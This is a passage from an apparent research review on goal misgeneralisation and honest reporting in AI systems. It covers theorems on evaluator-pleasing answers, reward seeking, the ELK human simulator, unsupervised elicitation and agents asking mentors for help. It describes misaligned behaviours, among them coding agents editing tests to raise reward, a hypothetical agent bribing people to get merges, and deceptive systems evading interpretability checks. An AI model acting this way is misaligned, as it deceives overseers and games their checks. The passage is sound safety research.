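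By a lemma, if the environment is ambiguous between two such goals, and training may return any agent that is optimal for U on S, then it may return one that pursues Ũ elsewhere. The proof uses an agent that always chooses a best policy for Ũ. On S, this policy is also best for U, so training may return this agent. Under the distribution where the goals diverge, the agent competently pursues Ũ instead of U. The argument would also work under the weaker condition that at least one policy is best for both goals under each training distribution.

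The main theorem comes from having U reward true answers and Ũ reward answers that match the evaluator's judgment. The environment is ambiguous between these goals if the evaluator is always right in training, and the goals diverge under any distribution outside training where the evaluator makes mistakes. The paper's example is a system that predicts whether code is correct. Even if an engineer labels every training program correctly, the system may learn to predict the engineer's label, and would then approve a program whose flaw is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

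The theorem assumes that training is indifferent, meaning that for all the developers know, it may return any agent that is optimal on S. An inductive bias that reliably favoured honesty would break this assumption. The theorem therefore shows that correct feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, not that training will produce a dishonest one or is even likely to. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

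Some of the other assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. One is that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and another is that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. A real system might represent the world in terms that don't correspond to human concepts, and then it would be unclear what an honest answer was. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward, and even then it holds only for almost all environments.

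The result applies to training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal computation. Shah and colleagues suggest using such methods to select systems that behave well for the right reasons, but warn that training might then produce a deceptive system that those methods also fail to detect.

### When reward itself is the rival goal

The goals "do what the developers intend" and "do whatever earns reward" lead to the same action wherever the reward is correct. They lead to different actions only where the reward is wrong, and there the second goal earns more reward. Examples that distinguish the two goals exist, but they teach the system the wrong one.

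Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system whose goal is to get people to click "merge", which accepts its changes into a project. At first, the best way to do this is to write useful code. Once the system is capable enough, breaking into banks and bribing people works better.

Repairing a flawed reward stops it from favoring the wrong goal, but the repaired reward still doesn't distinguish that goal from the intended one. For example, coding agents can sometimes earn reward by editing the tests that check their work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* includes a control in which the researchers restored the original tests before grading, so editing them couldn't raise the reward. Under this reward, an agent that wants to fix the bug and an agent that wants a high score should both fix the bug.

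Developers could instead penalise agents that edit the tests. This would count against the goal "make the tests pass", but "get the highest final score" would fit the penalty too. A goal defined by the training signal will fit any correction made through that signal.

A system might adopt the goal of seeking reward because it is simple. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this is a natural hypothesis because such a system can get from its goal to the behaviour that training favours without unnecessary reasoning. A system with an unrelated long-term aim would have to work out that earning reward now will help it later. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that both kinds of system, and others guided by a patchwork of habits, can behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*,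 acknowledges that this account leaves out how a system's reflection might change its motivations.

More varied training could even favour reward-seeking. A comment on *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* argues that a habit that applies in every environment, such as thinking about what will earn reward, may be reinforced in all of them. Varied training works well against proxies such as "run to the corner" because they fail in some environments, but "get reward" never fails by the standard that training uses. This argument is theoretical and depends on whether what a system learns in one environment transfers to others.

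Even after a failure, it can be hard to tell whether the reward was wrong. InstructGPT, an early language model from OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave a user detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned "give informative answers" from harmless questions. But the people who compared its answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have taught the model to give answers like this one by rewarding them.

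### Relying on inductive bias

If the examples can't settle which goal a system learns, its inductive biases might still favour the intended one. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the system has already worked out what is going on. But simulating a person could be simpler if the system's internal state is hard to put into human terms.

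Developers can try to influence the choice by adding a reward or penalty that doesn't depend on the right answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that earns this reward dishonestly, by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video.

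The maze experiments by Brown and Young suggest that biases are partly predictable, but not that they favour what designers want. Crosses influenced their agents' preferences most and the colour black least. These patterns could help a designer predict which proxy an agent will learn in a similar maze, but they don't obviously apply to honesty in a language model. Documents that state the developer's reasons can shift a model's biases, though a small share of contrary examples can undo much of the effect.

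A more direct way to rely on bias is to use concepts that a language model has already learned. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that labels data without human answers. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In earlier tests with small training sets, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. The method fails when the intended concept isn't salient to the model. For example, it did no better than guessing when the concept was an invented preference for poems that mention the sun.

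A concept that stands out more than the intended one can also mislead these methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. The result with the character is especially relevant to the human simulator, because the feature that competed with the truth was what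 somebody believes.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Another hope is that a model trained to answer honestly on questions people can check will also answer honestly on questions they can't. Researchers usually study this by training a model on easy problems and testing it on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a continuing dispute, in which some studies find easy training data almost as good as hard data and others find hard data clearly better.

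Some of this evidence is weak. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) compares several versions of a small model, each trained on a different subset of problems. It reports that only the version trained on the hardest problems did better than the original model on a difficult mathematics test. That version scored 40%, while the original and the version trained on easy problems each scored 33.3%. The test had 15 questions, so the difference was one question.

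*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that almost every training method tested improved results on harder problems in the same form as the training problems. But when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different form, the gains were close to zero or negative, although training in two stages helped considerably.

Canavan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity while it processed statements about which of two numbers was larger, then used the classifier to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the classifier ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, a strong result for such different tasks. With the 8-billion-parameter version, it did so only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining easy labelled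 data with unsupervised methods helped in some tests but not reliably.

Even excellent results on hard problems wouldn't show that a model had become an honest reporter. Researchers can score these tests only because somebody knows the answers, and a model simulating a sufficiently expert person would give the same ones. A better test would train a model with evaluators who lack information that the researchers have. That would at least show whether the model reports the truth or what its evaluators believe when the two differ. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where no one has the right answers, a method could fail without anyone noticing.

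### Asking and deferring

Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep every hypothesis that fits the data, instead of settling on one during training, and defer to a person when those hypotheses conflict. The assistant trained before the pandemic could notice that "where she prefers" and "in restaurants" now call for different bookings, and ask her which she wants. Her answer would distinguish the two hypotheses, which no example in the training data did.

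It is hard to decide how much disagreement between hypotheses should make the system ask. If it acts only when they are unanimous, it may hardly ever act. For example, if it keeps 100 hypotheses and each independently departs from the intended action in 1% of new situations, all 100 will match that action only 37% of the time. Weighting hypotheses by their probability avoids this, but then the result depends on the starting weights. If a proxy goal starts with 99% of the weight, the intended goal has the rest, and every training example fits both, the proxy still has 99% at the end and the system will rarely ask.

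Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for help instead when developers can't, before deployment, reach any level that separates the goals. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested a simpler version of this idea in CoinRun. Like the agents in the earlier CoinRun experiments, theirs had learned to run to the end of each level. In test levels with the coin in random places, it could let an expert, a second agent trained on such levels, make individual moves.

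The agent reached the coin more often when it asked for help whenever it was unsure which move to make than when it acted alone. But it usually asked after it had run past the coin and reached the wall. Asking when its internal representation of the screen looked unusual worked better. Neither method beat asking at random moments, probably because random requests brought in the expert before the agent made its mistake.

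To find out how much better the agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained separate programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One program, given the screen, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. Another, given only the agent's internal representation, asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges. Both did far better than asking at random. The researchers conclude that the agent probably doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, it can't detect that the coin has moved, and no rule for asking based on its internal state can fully make up for that.

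This experiment used one agent with one learned goal, so it didn't test whether keeping several hypotheses would work better. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments. The agents never encountered the expert in training, and each request for help reduced their score. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible with access to the test conditions.

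Asking also requires a system to recognise when it is unsure. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments that have no objectively correct answer. The methods they tested assigned roughly as much confidence to answers on the value judgments as to answers on the mathematics, so a system that used this confidence to decide when to ask would often fail to ask.

A system that asked at the right moments would still need someone who could answer. If the system guarding the diamond kept both reporters, they would give different answers about a plan that ended with a tampered camera. The person watching the video would agree with the human simulator, because it predicts what they believe. Asking them therefore can't reveal which reporter is honest, but the difference between the answers could still be a reason not to carry out the plan.
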